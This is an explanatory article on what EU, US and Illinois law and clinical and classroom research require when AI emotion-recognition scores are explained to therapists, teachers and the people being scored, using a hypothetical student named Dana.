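Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the Act has banned the sale and use of AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The dashboard that scores Dana's distress from her face or voice and shows the score to her teacher is therefore illegal in the EU, and explaining the score would not make it legal. Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

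In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission reads the medical exception narrowly, limiting it to therapeutic uses of approved medical devices. Under them, a system meant to detect burnout or depression in a workplace or school remains prohibited. The guidelines aren't binding, and a developer could argue in court that finding a depressed student is a medical reason. For now, a school in the EU would be taking a considerable risk by using such a system.

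The ban may apply to Dana's therapist, depending on where she works. In private practice, she is outside the settings it covers. If she is the school's counsellor and uses the same software on the same student, the ban applies unless her use falls under the medical exception.

The ban doesn't apply in courts unless the person being analysed is there as an employee. It doesn't apply at borders either, where the Act classifies lie detectors as high-risk.

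### What high-risk status will require

Emotion recognition that the Act doesn't ban is high-risk, because Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, names it under biometrics. Heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms* reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines on classification, even a smartwatch that detects feelings while tracking heart rate would count. Kowalski (2026) explains in *AI Act* that the same draft classifies a system by what it is for, whether or not a human is involved. A vendor couldn't escape the rules by pointing out that the therapist makes the final decision.

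Text systems can still be high-risk on other grounds, because Annex III also lists systems that help judges interpret facts and apply the law, and systems that evaluate what students have learned. A transcript tool built to help Dana's judge assess her testimony would probably fall under the first category. One built for a private therapist might not be on the list, although it could be high-risk as a medical device.

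The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, the organisation or professional that uses it. Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and foreseeable risks, and that help the deployer interpret its output. Where appropriate, the instructions must also state how well the system performs for particular groups, which a therapist would want to know before using it on an autistic teenager.

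The Act does not require every high-risk system to produce explanations of its outputs. The provider must describe, "where applicable", features that help explain an output, and must make the system transparent enough for deployers to use its output properly. Lawyers can disagree about how much transparency this requires for a neural network. A provider could plausibly comply by supplying good documentation, without explaining any individual score.

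Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it. The person in charge must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to over-reliance and disregard its output. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to someone with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to inform people when a system listed in Annex III helps make decisions about them. These duties are sensible, but oversight depends on someone being able to tell when an emotion score of 0.80 is wrong, and training alone may not make that possible.

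Emotion recognition may also face an outside examiner, although most providers of software on the Annex III list assess their own compliance. Biometric systems can require an independent assessment body, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives emotion recognition its own code for authorising such bodies. Dana won't see the assessment, but someone other than the seller would have read the file.

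### What the 2026 amendments postponed

Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. A week before that date, the amending regulation took effect and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The legislators explained that technical standards were late and that many countries hadn't set up the necessary authorities. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the Commission wanted the start date to depend on when standards arrived, but that Parliament and Council insisted on fixed dates.

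| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education | 2 February 2025 |
| Telling people that emotion recognition is operating | 2 August 2026 |
| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | 2 August 2026 on paper, but doubtful before 2 December 2027 |
| Instructions, oversight and other duties for Annex III systems | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
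| Deadline for older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

The duty to tell people about emotion recognition already applies. It comes from Article 50, which the amendments left in place for emotion systems. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) notes that the duty applies whether or not a product is classed as high-risk. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, deployers must give the notice no later than a person's first exposure to the system. Some law enforcement uses are exempt. Kowalski explains that the Commission prescribes no particular form of notice, and gives the example of signs at every entrance to an exhibition room where cameras estimate visitors' ages.

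Dana would learn from a sign of that kind that software is analysing her, but not that she scored 0.80, what the score means, how often it is wrong or who will see it. Article 26 contains a separate duty to tell her that a high-risk system is helping somebody make a decision about her, but that duty is among those postponed to December 2027. A notice also doesn't make an unlawful use lawful, so a school that announces its emotion recognition is still breaking the ban, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood points out.

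The amendments also weakened a rule about the people who read these scores. Organisations previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that staff using AI understood it well enough. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that they now only have to help staff develop that understanding, without guaranteeing any particular level. A clinic could probably comply by offering its therapists a course, even if none of them could explain a score of 0.80 after taking it.

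Accountability also requires an authority to answer to, and in much of the EU that authority isn't ready. Countries had until August 2025 to name the authorities that enforce the Act. When the Future of Privacy Forum checked in 2026, only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had fully notified the Commission of their contact points. Notifications from Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain were awaiting a final national decision.

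### Does the right to an explanation apply yet?

Article 86 is the part of the Act that comes closest to what Dana needs. According to AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), the Commission's original proposal gave no rights to people affected by AI systems, and this right was added during the negotiations. Article 86 applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer.

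It is hard to say whether she can demand them today. The amendments postponed three sections of the Act's third chapter, but the right is in the ninth, and the European Commission's *Article 86* page shows it unchanged. The *Article 86* page on the reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the right's starting date as 2 August 2026. Going by the wording, the right is in force.

But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. If Dana asked for an explanation tomorrow, her clinic could reply that no system on the list will legally be high-risk until 2 December 2027. Dana could answer that Annex III already names emotion recognition, and that legislators could have delayed Article 86 explicitly if they had wanted to. Both readings are reasonable, so until a court or the Commission settles the matter,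 Dana shouldn't count on having a right to an explanation before that date.

She may have to wait longer than that, because under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before that date only if their design later changes significantly. A single sale before that date exempts every later copy of the same model. Read literally, the exemption covers Article 86 as well as the technical duties, so a private clinic could keep using a 2026 product without having to give anyone an explanation. Systems intended for public authorities, such as courts, must comply by August 2030. It is unclear how much retraining would count as a significant change in a neural network's design, and the answer may decide most cases involving software that its makers update every few months.

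Even when the right applies, it is narrower than its title suggests. The deployer has to explain what part the AI system played and what the decision mainly rested on. A judge might satisfy that by telling Dana that the court saw the score, gave it little weight and relied mainly on two witnesses. She would then know what to appeal, but not why the software produced 0.80. BEUC wants Article 86 explanations to be good enough for people to challenge AI decisions effectively. For an emotion score, the explanation would have to include what the number measured and how reliable it is.

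The consequences of refusing an explanation are also weaker. Under the Act, large companies can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaching the notice duty. The Act's list of fines doesn't mention Article 86, so penalties for ignoring that article will depend mostly on national law.

### What data protection law adds

Dana has older rights under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions that significantly affect someone and are based solely on automated processing. If a contract or her explicit consent allows such a decision, she can ask for a human to intervene, give her view and contest the result. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

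For years lawyers disagreed about what that phrase required. The Court of Justice answered in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer, CK, a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by the firm now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK wanted to know how the assessment worked, and the firm claimed the details were a trade secret.

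The judges ruled that CK was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. They said a complex formula or a detailed account of every step wouldn't be enough, because an ordinary person couldn't use it. They suggested that a company could instead tell people how much a change in their data would have changed the outcome. Dana, for example, might be told that her score would have been 0.55 instead of 0.80 if she had spoken at her usual pitch.

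A black box can meet this standard, because an engineer can change an input and watch the output without being able to read the network's weights. The words "actually applied" also appear to rule out an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. But even with a perfect account of how pitch affected her score, Dana wouldn't know whether pitch has anything to do with her distress.

The Court also limited the trade-secret defence. A company that wants to withhold information must show it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the secret against the person's right to know. National law can't exclude access in every case involving a trade secret. The Research Executive Agency had been able to rely on commercial interests against Breyer, who was asking on behalf of the public. Someone asking about a decision based on her own data now has a better chance of getting access.

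The word "solely" leaves a gap. If Dana's therapist reads the score, talks to her and then decides, the decision isn't solely automated, and the right to know the logic may disappear. The Court narrowed this gap in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, by holding that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if whoever receives it "draws strongly" on it. That probably covers a clinic that sends everyone above 0.75 for an urgent assessment, but probably not a therapist who glances at the number before a session. To establish which of these happened, Dana would need to know how heavily her therapist relied on the score, and the therapist may not be able to tell her.

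Article 86 of the AI Act was partly meant for this situation, since it gives a right to an explanation when a person makes the decision on the basis of an AI output. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide that right, so it is supposed to complement that law. While Article 86 remains doubtful, the least protected decisions are those in which a human takes the score seriously but doesn't simply follow it. Most therapists and judges would describe their own decisions that way.

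Data protection authorities can't supervise judges acting in their judicial role, and when police and prosecutors process data in criminal cases, a separate directive applies instead of the GDPR. If the score is used in a court case, Dana's practical route is to challenge it in that case.

The GDPR may change too. The Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, and Kowalski reported in August 2026 that the European Parliament was still considering them.

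## What would a therapist need explained?

Therapists usually work from a formulation, an account of why this client has these difficulties now. Dana's might be that she began losing sleep when her parents separated, stopped seeing friends because she was tired, and now takes their silence as proof that nobody likes her. Each part gives the therapist something to try, such as working on her sleep or testing her belief about her friends. The therapist would revise the account if they learned that her friends had been calling all along.

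"Distress 0.80" doesn't fit anywhere in that account. It doesn't show what is distressing Dana, when the distress began or what keeps it going, and her therapist probably already assumed some distress, since Dana came for help.

The ethics code that the American Psychological Association adopted in 2002 also requires psychologists to have enough information to support their assessments. They should use tests that researchers have validated for people like the client, or describe the limits of the results. They remain responsible for interpreting a test even if a computer scores it. They must also obtain informed consent and explain the results to the client. Other professions have their own codes, but a therapist who relied on a number she couldn't interpret would struggle to comply with most of them.

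These duties lead to five things that Dana's therapist would need. The examples are invented.

| Need | Reason | Example for Dana |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence in symptom terms | Formulations consist of symptoms and events | "At 4:10 she describes waking at 3 a.m. most nights" |
| Reasons for and against | The therapist has to choose between competing accounts | Long pauses raised the score, and talk of weekend plans lowered it |
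| Uncertainty | It affects how much more checking to do | "Repeated runs gave 0.50 to 0.92" |
| Fit to this client | A tool that works for adults may fail for a student | "No test results for people under 18" |
| An account Dana can discuss | She has to consent, and she may know why the score is wrong | "The program picked up long pauses. What was happening then?" |

Most of what a therapist would need explained concerns the evidence behind the score and the people the developers tested it on. None of it requires the therapist to understand the network's weights.

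### Clinicians preferred symptoms to single words

*CHiRPE* (Fong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the most direct evidence on what clinicians find clear. The study used 943 transcripts from 581 people aged 12 to 30 at 24 sites, and its system screens interview transcripts for psychosis risk. Interviewers asked standard questions about 15 kinds of experience, such as suspiciousness and ideas of guilt.

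The software uses the interviewer's questions to divide each transcript by symptom. A language model rewrites each part as a short summary in the third person. A second model classifies each summary as coming from someone at high risk or a healthy person, and the majority label becomes the result for the whole interview.

CHiRPE's reported accuracy is above 90%, but 83.6% of the transcripts came from people at high risk, so a program that always answered "high risk" would have been right about 84% of the time. One version of CHiRPE flagged 93% of the high-risk interviews and cleared 81% of the healthy ones. In a clinic where 10 of every 100 people were at high risk, those rates would produce about 9 correct flags and 17 false alarms. The interview itself is designed to identify people at high risk, so these results don't show that the system can forecast who will develop psychosis.

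To explain a result, the researchers used SHAP, a common feature attribution method, to estimate how far each word pushed the model towards "high risk". They consulted clinicians on new ways to present these estimates. Then 28 psychiatrists, clinical psychologists and trained research assistants rated how interpretable each format was, from 1 to 5.

| Format | What the clinician sees | Mean rating |
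|---|---|---|
| Word-level plot | A bar for each of the most influential words | 2.18 |
| Heatmap | The text with influential words coloured in | 2.50 |
| Symptom plot | A bar for each symptom | 3.71 |
| Single narrative | A short paragraph on one symptom, with a quotation | 4.08 |
| Several narratives | Paragraphs on several symptoms | 4.21 |
| Selected sentences | The most influential sentences, by symptom | 4.25 |
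| Symptom plot with narrative | The bars and a paragraph | 4.32 |

Clinicians rated the combination of graph and narrative highest, but the four highest-rated formats didn't differ significantly. They more clearly preferred text organised by symptom to isolated words. This makes sense, because a therapist can do very little with knowing that "just" and "always" raised Dana's score, but can ask Dana about a sentence that describes constant guilt.

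The study measured preference and perceived clarity. Respondents made no decisions about patients, so it doesn't show that any format would lead to better decisions. They also read that the system was more than 90% accurate before being asked which style they liked, which may have made their answers more favorable.

Another language model wrote the popular narratives, and an automatic check found that 6.76% of their statements, about one in 15, contradicted the source text. A therapist reading a fluent paragraph about Dana would have no way to tell which statements did so. One respondent asked whether the system had received the full transcript or only a summary. The classifier had worked from summaries, and a clinician ought to know this before treating its output as a reading of the client's own words.

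Therapists can check a score more easily when it comes with quotations from the interview. *HiMA-MDD* (2026) describes a system that scores depression symptoms separately and attaches passages to each score. In one example, it gave the maximum score of 3 for depressed mood and quoted the person talking about having "hit rock bottom". A therapist who reads that passage can disagree with the 3, perhaps because the person was describing how they felt last year.

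It is harder to do this for faces and voices. The system in *Explainable Multimodal Depression Recognition in Clinical Interviews via PHQ-Aligned Symptom Summarization* (2025) combines words, voice and facial information, and summarizes them in the terms of a depression questionnaire. The format is familiar, but it could let an inference from a face pass for something the client reported. If a summary of Dana's session contained the phrase "low mood", her therapist would need to know whether Dana had described her mood or the system had inferred it from her still face. An explanation in symptom terms should therefore identify the source of each statement.

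Links from an AI's statements to their sources help only if people follow them. In *Exploring Customizable Interactive Tools for Therapeutic Homework Support in Mental Health Counseling* (2026), therapists tried TheraTrack, a tool that links its AI-generated statements to the client's data. Some sceptical therapists built trust by checking the statements. But participants also found it hard to imagine that the tool could invent anything, because the links were there.

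### A framework for psychiatry

CHiRPE adds explanations to a model that clinicians can't follow. In *Explainable artificial intelligence for mental health through transparency and interpretability for understandability*, Joyce, Kormilitzin and colleagues (2023) argue for a more demanding standard: a trustworthy system has to be valid, reliable and understandable. They divide understandability into transparency and interpretability.

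They call a model transparent if its inputs, and the features it derives from them, correspond to things clinicians recognise or have a clinically meaningful relationship to each other. They call it interpretable if at least one of these holds:

- Someone can describe how the calculation turns inputs into outputs.
- The model's parameters have a clinical meaning.
- The display lets a clinician explore how the output changes with the inputs.

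Their model example is logistic regression, which meets all three conditions. Suppose a model for Dana used only her questionnaire answers about sleep problems and hopelessness, each from 0 to 3, with these invented weights:

log-odds = −3 + 0.8 × sleep + 1.0 × hopelessness

If Dana answered 3 for sleep and 2 for hopelessness, the sum would be −3 + 2.4 + 2.0 = 1.4. The standard formula 1 / (1 + e^−1.4) turns this into a probability of 0.80. Her therapist could see that sleep contributed 2.4 and hopelessness 2.0, and could work out that an answer of 1 for hopelessness would have lowered the probability to 0.60. If the therapist knew that Dana was sleeping badly because of building work next door, she would have a good reason to discount part of the score.

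The third condition is looser than the usual meaning of an interpretable model, since an interactive display doesn't let anyone follow the model's calculation. Joyce and colleagues include it because they expect most useful models to be too complex to meet the other two. The requirement for transparent inputs limits how far a developer can exploit this looseness. For example, a slider for "component 613" of a voice recording would be interactive but would fail that requirement, because no therapist would know what she was changing.

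The framework also takes account of how clinicians reason. In the researchers' example, 80% of people with psychosis have abnormal beliefs. As with scowls and anger, a clinician needs something other than that figure, because she sees the symptom and wants to know which diagnosis best explains it. If Dana speaks slowly, the possible explanations might include depression, poor sleep, a sedating medicine and the effort of using a second language. A useful display would compare them, whereas a single bar for "distress" shows only the developer's preferred explanation.

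For complex data such as images, Joyce and colleagues recommend using opaque models only for preprocessing. A neural network could measure pauses or facial action units, which a person can check against the recording, and a simple model could then combine them. They concede this may not work if there are too many measurements or if the final step needs a complicated model. But they doubt that a system that stays opaque for either reason would be useful when the stakes are high.

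This seems like the right design for a therapist, but it solves only part of the problem. Validity and reliability are intentionally outside the framework's scope and left to other work.

### What five Danish screeners trusted

*Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025) shows how clinicians respond to a model built largely along these lines. The researchers interviewed five psychologists from the nine-person screening team at a clinic that offers online therapy to adults across Denmark. The team reads questionnaires to decide who should have a full interview.

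The model uses answers from six questionnaires and some background information to estimate which of four treatments a person needs: the one for depression, panic disorder, social phobia or a specific phobia. It first turns each questionnaire into a score, much as a clinician would add up the answers, then combines the scores using a form of logistic regression. The developers trained it on the records of 1,068 adults, treating the clinic psychologists' choice of treatment as the correct answer.

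In an interview of up to an hour, each psychologist thought aloud while using a prototype to work through fictional patient cases. Three features helped build trust.

One was a picture of uncertainty. The software makes 100 predictions for the same person, each time switching off a random 5% of the network, and draws the results as a violin plot, a shape that is widest where most of the predictions fall. The psychologists often mixed up the terms "confidence" and "uncertainty" but read the shapes correctly. One said that if the shapes for two conditions overlapped too much, the team should review the case. Dana's predictions could average 0.80 whether they ranged from 0.78 to 0.82 or from 0.45 to 0.95, but the wider range would show more uncertainty. A narrow shape shows only that the model's predictions are consistent, and they can still be wrong.

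The screen also showed reasons for and against each prediction. One invented patient, Mark, was afraid of bridges and had low scores on every questionnaire. The model recommended treatment for a specific phobia, and the explanation showed that Mark had ticked a box saying he had one. Several psychologists had missed this. The explanation helped because it directed them to a fact in the record that they could check.

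Finally, the reasons used scores the psychologists already knew, such as the PHQ-9 total for depression. The psychologists were less happy when the reasons included background characteristics with no explanation of why they mattered. Kelly and colleagues suggest adding displays that show how changing one answer would change a prediction.

The psychologists trusted the model for little beyond screening. They would let it send clear cases to an interview, but not reject anyone or make a diagnosis. One participant said the model thinks like a screener but "doesn't think like a clinician does". The psychologists limited its role mainly because it couldn't read what patients had written in their own words, where they looked for suicide risk and complications. They also wanted to know how severe a condition was, which the model didn't estimate.

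Kelly and colleagues note that guidelines on suicide now favour an individual formulation over sorting people into risk categories, so a red "high risk" label may not be enough for a therapist. A passage in which someone describes a suicide plan would be more useful for a formulation than a score.

The study is limited because it involved five people from one clinic, four of whom already used generative AI privately, and because the interviewer had designed the model. *Clinicians’ Attitudes and Perceptions on the Adoption of AI in Mental Health*, a review of other research, found more concern among mental health nurses, who doubted that AI could understand human experience.

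The psychologists never saw any accuracy figures, and their trust grew partly because the model agreed with them. One participant noticed this weakness, saying "who knows if I'm wrong and this is wrong as well". The study therefore shows what made a model seem trustworthy. Experiments in other areas of medicine have found that explanations can mislead clinicians. Dana's therapist would need to see the model's error rates as well as the violin plot.

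### Much less is known about faces and voices

CHiRPE analyses transcripts and the Danish model analyses questionnaires. Neither uses faces or voices, so their results apply only indirectly to Dana's score.

*Voice and speech as digital biomarkers of mental health* (Uy, Shaaban and Arnaout, 2026) reviewed 68 studies of voice, most of them about depression. Only two tested their findings on a separate dataset. Only one analysed the speech of both clinician and patient in a consultation, and none evaluated background voice monitoring during routine care.

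The review also sorted voice features by whether a clinician could understand them. Anybody can hear slow speech or long pauses, and depressed people generally showed more of both. Only a computer can measure jitter and shimmer, which are tiny irregularities in pitch and loudness, but they loosely correspond to a rough or unsteady voice. Other features are mathematical descriptions of sound with no everyday equivalent. In 29 of the 68 studies, the main finding rested on features a clinician could hear directly, and in 13 it rested on purely technical ones.

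A tool that reported longer pauses would therefore give Dana's therapist something to check. But Uy and colleagues warn that a feature can be easy to understand and still be poorly validated. They also describe a study in which speech predicted loneliness when people described a picture, but not when the same people told stories freely. Most of the research used set tasks like the picture description, whereas therapy is a conversation in which the therapist's questions affect how the client speaks. A therapist would need to know what people were doing when researchers recorded them for the validation study.

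She would also need to know how much those people resembled Dana. *Bridging AI innovation and healthcare* cites a study that found 1,030 different combinations of symptoms among 3,703 patients with major depression, fewer than four patients per combination on average. A tool might detect depression in people who slow down but miss it in those who become agitated. The same article reports that a review of 308 psychiatric prediction models found only one that had been formally assessed for usefulness in practice.

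A study in a different field gives a hint of what clinicians want from video. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) followed clinicians using AI to look for signs of cerebral palsy in films of infants. The first prototype gave only a percentage. When a specialist called Hanne saw "Total CP risk score: 1%" after her own examination, she looked troubled and wanted to compare the prediction with her own judgement. With a later version, Hanne and a colleague went straight to the last 30 seconds of a film, where the system had indicated higher risk, and discussed what they could see.

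The same design would help Dana's therapist find the moment that produced the 0.80. She might discover that Dana was crying or looking for her glasses. But the therapist would still have to ask Dana what a lowered brow meant, whereas specialists in cerebral palsy know which movements to look for.

### What the client is owed

Dana can't help interpret the score if she doesn't know about the software. In slides for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Kintsugi described its voice tool as running in the background of a call, giving the clinician a "gentle cue" and remaining "invisible to the patient". The company presented this as a convenience, but a patient who hadn't been told beforehand would have had no chance to refuse.

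*The Agony of Opacity* (Pendse, Gergle and colleagues, 2025) argues that people in severe distress are owed a higher standard of explanation than ordinary users. The paper is about chatbots, but much of its argument applies here. It cites research suggesting that distress makes people more likely to read neutral information negatively, jump to conclusions and accept new information as fact, particularly from an apparent authority. A client who learns that a computer has rated her distress at 0.80 may take the score as a diagnosis.

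Pendse and colleagues propose treating consent as a continuing conversation. Mental health care often begins with an explanation of what will happen, the limits of confidentiality and where to complain. They want people who use AI for support to have something similar, and help interpreting its outputs for themselves. They avoid the word "explainability" because they think an explanation can make the client a passive recipient of someone else's account of her.

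Even if the same research is a reason to keep the score from Dana, she should know that the software is being used, because she can't consent to an analysis she doesn't know about. Therapists who tried TheraTrack wanted to choose which charts clients would see, and one didn't want clients to read the AI summaries at all. Such caution seems reasonable when deciding how to word a particular result and when to share it.

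A therapist could explain the score in a few sentences. She might tell Dana that a program had compared her voice with recordings of other people, that it had picked up long pauses, and that it often makes mistakes. Then she could ask what Dana remembers about that part of the conversation. She should also decide beforehand what answer would lead her to set the score aside, because otherwise Dana would only appear to have a say.

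### What the rules require

In the United States, the FDA generally regulates software that helps to diagnose or treat patients as a medical device. Congress exempted some decision-support software in 2016, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. To qualify, software must meet four criteria, one of which is that a health professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software. The agency counts psychologists and clinical social workers among these professionals.

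To meet that criterion, the FDA recommends that developers provide:

- the software's purpose and the patients it is for
- the information it uses, and why that information is relevant
- a plain-language account of how it was developed, on what data, and how well it performed, including any groups for whom it is untested or unreliable
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected data

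This is close to what Dana's therapist needs, and the agency applies it quite strictly. One of its examples is software that ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies. The software still counts as a device because it doesn't supply the full study reports or identify the studies that best match the patient.

Good explanations can't exempt most emotion AI, though, because another criterion excludes software that analyses medical images or signals from the exemption. The FDA counts any image as medical if software analyses it for a medical purpose, even if it was taken for another reason. One of the FDA's examples is software that diagnoses bronchitis from the sound of people coughing or reciting sentences. A tool that diagnosed depression from Dana's face or voice would almost certainly be a device, however good its explanations were. Kintsugi had applied for authorisation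 through the FDA's De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device.

A tool that reads only a transcript might meet the criterion on signals, but it would still have to meet the others. The guidance isn't binding, and it concerns medical uses. A company that sells a "distress" score for general wellness could argue that its product isn't a medical device, even if therapists use it.

Professional guidance puts more of the burden on the therapist. In its 2025 ethical guidance on AI, the APA asks psychologists who provide health services to tell clients about their use of AI and obtain consent, to evaluate tools for accuracy and bias, and to keep the final decision themselves. A psychologist can't evaluate a tool this way without information from its developer, and the APA can't make a software company supply it.

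Illinois has gone much further. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which became law in August 2025, prohibits licensed therapists from allowing AI to "detect emotions or mental states". The act lets AI draft treatment plans if the therapist reviews and approves them, but it makes no such exception for detecting emotions. Dana's therapist therefore couldn't use the 0.80 in Illinois even if she understood it and Dana agreed. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation.

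The prohibition isn't limited to biometric data, so unlike the EU's emotion rules, it also covers software that infers emotions from a transcript. It would probably cover a system like CHiRPE if a court accepted that psychosis risk is a mental state. But the act doesn't define "detect", and it allows AI to help prepare therapy notes, so it is unclear whether a note-taking program breaks the law by writing that a client seemed anxious.

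The act permits AI to support therapy in which a session is recorded or transcribed only if the client first receives written notice of the AI and its specific purpose, and explicitly agrees. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent, and the client can withdraw consent later. A tool "invisible to the patient" wouldn't meet these requirements.

The act excludes physicians from its definition of licensed professionals, so a psychiatrist in Illinois could still consult an emotion score that a psychologist there is not allowed to use. But psychiatric training does not make an unexplained score of 0.80 easier to interpret.

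## What would a teacher need explained?

A therapist can spend an hour with Dana, but her teacher is also teaching about 30 other students and may have only a few seconds to look at a dashboard and decide whether to walk over to her desk. He would have no time during the lesson to read the symptom-by-symptom paragraphs that clinicians liked, and he isn't trained to diagnose.

What he needs to know also depends on what the school uses the software for.

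| Use | What happens next | A typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Live display of engagement or confusion | The teacher repeats a point or moves on | The class sits through an explanation it didn't need |
| Adaptive tutoring | Software changes the next exercise or offers a hint | Dana gets easier work than she can do |
| Distress flag | An adult talks to Dana, her parents or a counsellor | A family worries for no reason, or nobody notices that Dana needs help |

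The EU bans most emotion detection in education when the software works from faces or voices, so the best-documented examples come from elsewhere, and there are fewer of them than you would expect from the publicity. According to *Integrating Attendance Tracking and Emotion Detection for Enhanced Student Engagement* (2026), most emotion detection in education targets online platforms or laboratories, not physical classrooms.

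### Classroom cameras in China

In 2018, Hangzhou No. 11 Middle School in eastern China put cameras above its blackboards. Its head teacher said the cameras could show "which classmates are concentrating in class and whose mind is wandering", according to Moon's *Pay attention at the back*. Sixth Tone's *Pilot Programs Are Spying on Kids in the Classroom* (2019) reports that the software recorded six behaviours, such as writing and lying on the desk, and seven expressions, including sad, scared and disappointed. It used these to score each student and showed the scores on a screen on the classroom wall.

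Students told the reporter that they no longer dared to nap or yawn in class, and collapsed on their desks and slept during breaks. By 2019 the school had stopped scoring expressions and took points off only for lying on the desk.

Niulanshan, a school in Beijing, was trying a rival system that checked each student once a second, or 2,400 times in a 40-minute lesson. Guo Yuzhuo, who had taught for more than 20 years, was fairly impressed, but she said the weekly reports were mostly numbers and teachers wanted to know more about what the numbers meant. Her principal asked whether a teacher at the front of a class needs AI to see that a student is asleep.

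A similar argument arose at Chinese universities in November 2026, after a screenshot from Nanjing University leaked. According to China Digital Times' *Translations* (2026), the screenshot showed that 95 of 159 expected students were present and that the "heads-up rate" was 92.63%, which works out at 88 of the 95. Ye Kefei, a blogger, objected that a student looking down may be concentrating on a textbook, while one looking up may be daydreaming.

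The heads-up rate is very easy to explain, since anybody with the video could count the raised heads. But nobody had justified inferring attention from posture. The university seems to have accepted this point. In a statement reported by ScienceNet.cn, it said it no longer counted raised heads because students now learn in more varied ways in class. It also denied using facial recognition without authorisation or linking attendance to grades. Other universities record similar figures, according to Caixin's *南京大学AI统计课堂“抬头率”争议* (2026).

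Teachers may also need an explanation for their own sake, because the same cameras can be used to judge them. Sixth Tone's *Heads Up! Can China’s AI Classrooms Really Tell When Students Are Learning?* (2026) interviewed Han Yanyan, a lecturer in southern China. Her university's training session showed pictures of boxes around students' faces, but she didn't know what the system would store or whether it would affect her annual review. She gave up her ice-breaking jokes, stayed close to the textbook and repeatedly told students to look at her. Those reminders would raise the heads-up rate whether or not anyone learned more.

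### An emotion label without a reason

Gutiérrez, Villegas-Ch and Luján-Mora (2025) describe a more elaborate system in *Implementing federated learning for privacy-preserving emotion detection in educational environments*. They added emotion detection to Moodle, a widely used coursework platform, and tested it with 150 university students and 20 teachers in Ecuador. Three models analyse the student's face, voice and writing on the student's device, and the recordings stay there. The software averages the models' probabilities and reports the emotion with the highest average.

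Teachers saw summaries for the whole class. In one example, they could also see a label such as "anxiety" and a confidence score beside a forum post, without the student's name. The researchers don't describe showing teachers the reasons for a label. Even a very short reason would have helped, because the voice model and the writing model can both give the label "confusion". A teacher who knew the label came from the writing could reread the post.

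He would also want to know what data the models were trained on. The researchers started with recordings of professional actors for the voice model and JAFFE for the face model. They describe JAFFE as captured in "uncontrolled scenarios", although the ten women in its photographs were posing. They added other datasets and then adapted the models to the students.

When the system reported anxiety, it was right 78% of the time by the researchers' main measure. Two educational psychologists who reviewed a sample of 120 cases agreed with about 70% of the anxiety labels, compared with 85% for happiness.

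Gutiérrez and colleagues report that student activity rose by 15% and grades by 12% from one semester to another. They describe no comparison group, so easier courses or growing familiarity with Moodle could account for some or all of the change.

Teachers particularly valued the class summaries around midterms, when reports of stress helped them adjust the workload. This is probably the most defensible use of the system, because a teacher can move a deadline without knowing which student was anxious, and a wrong guess does very little harm.

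Another approach is to ask the students. On EmoSense, a platform described by the Singapore university NTU (2026), students report whether they feel curious, confused or something else while software analyses their faces. The teacher then gets an overview of the class. If an overview like this showed students' reports separately from the software's readings, a teacher could see when the reading of Dana's face differed from Dana's own answer, and would have good reason to believe Dana.

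### What teachers have asked for

Tutoring software often has better evidence than a camera, because it records what students do. In interviews by Jin, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Sticky Help, Bounded Effects*, nine middle-school maths teachers watched a video of Lumilo, a dashboard that sorts students into four states:

- **Idle:** no action in the software for at least two minutes
- **Struggle:** three or more attempts to master a skill, without success, despite the software's help
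- **Misuse:** rapid guessing or abuse of hints
- **Doing well:** errors in fewer than 20% of the last ten actions

All nine teachers found such indicators useful for deciding when to step in, and they most often prioritized "idle" and "misuse". An idle student might be thinking, crying or working on paper, but "idle" is clearly not a diagnosis. The teachers treated the signals as a reason to go and look. One said that if many students were idle at once, the lesson was flawed. Another would quietly approach a slumped student to find out whether the cause was emotional or a language barrier.

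Jin and colleagues then analysed 1.4 million actions by 339 students in another tutoring system. Students whom the teacher had already helped were more likely to get help again, even after accounting for how they were doing at the time. Help was associated with better learning in the same session, but it didn't predict learning in later ones. A useful dashboard might therefore show which students the teacher hasn't visited lately. A daily distress flag beside Dana's name could make the imbalance worse.

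Some tutoring software acts on what it infers about a student's emotions, and the teacher may never see the inference. If a program inferred that Dana was frustrated and switched her to easier fractions, she and her teacher would both need to know that this had happened and how to reverse the switch. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff, 2025) argues that students should be able to see and change the profile such software builds of them.

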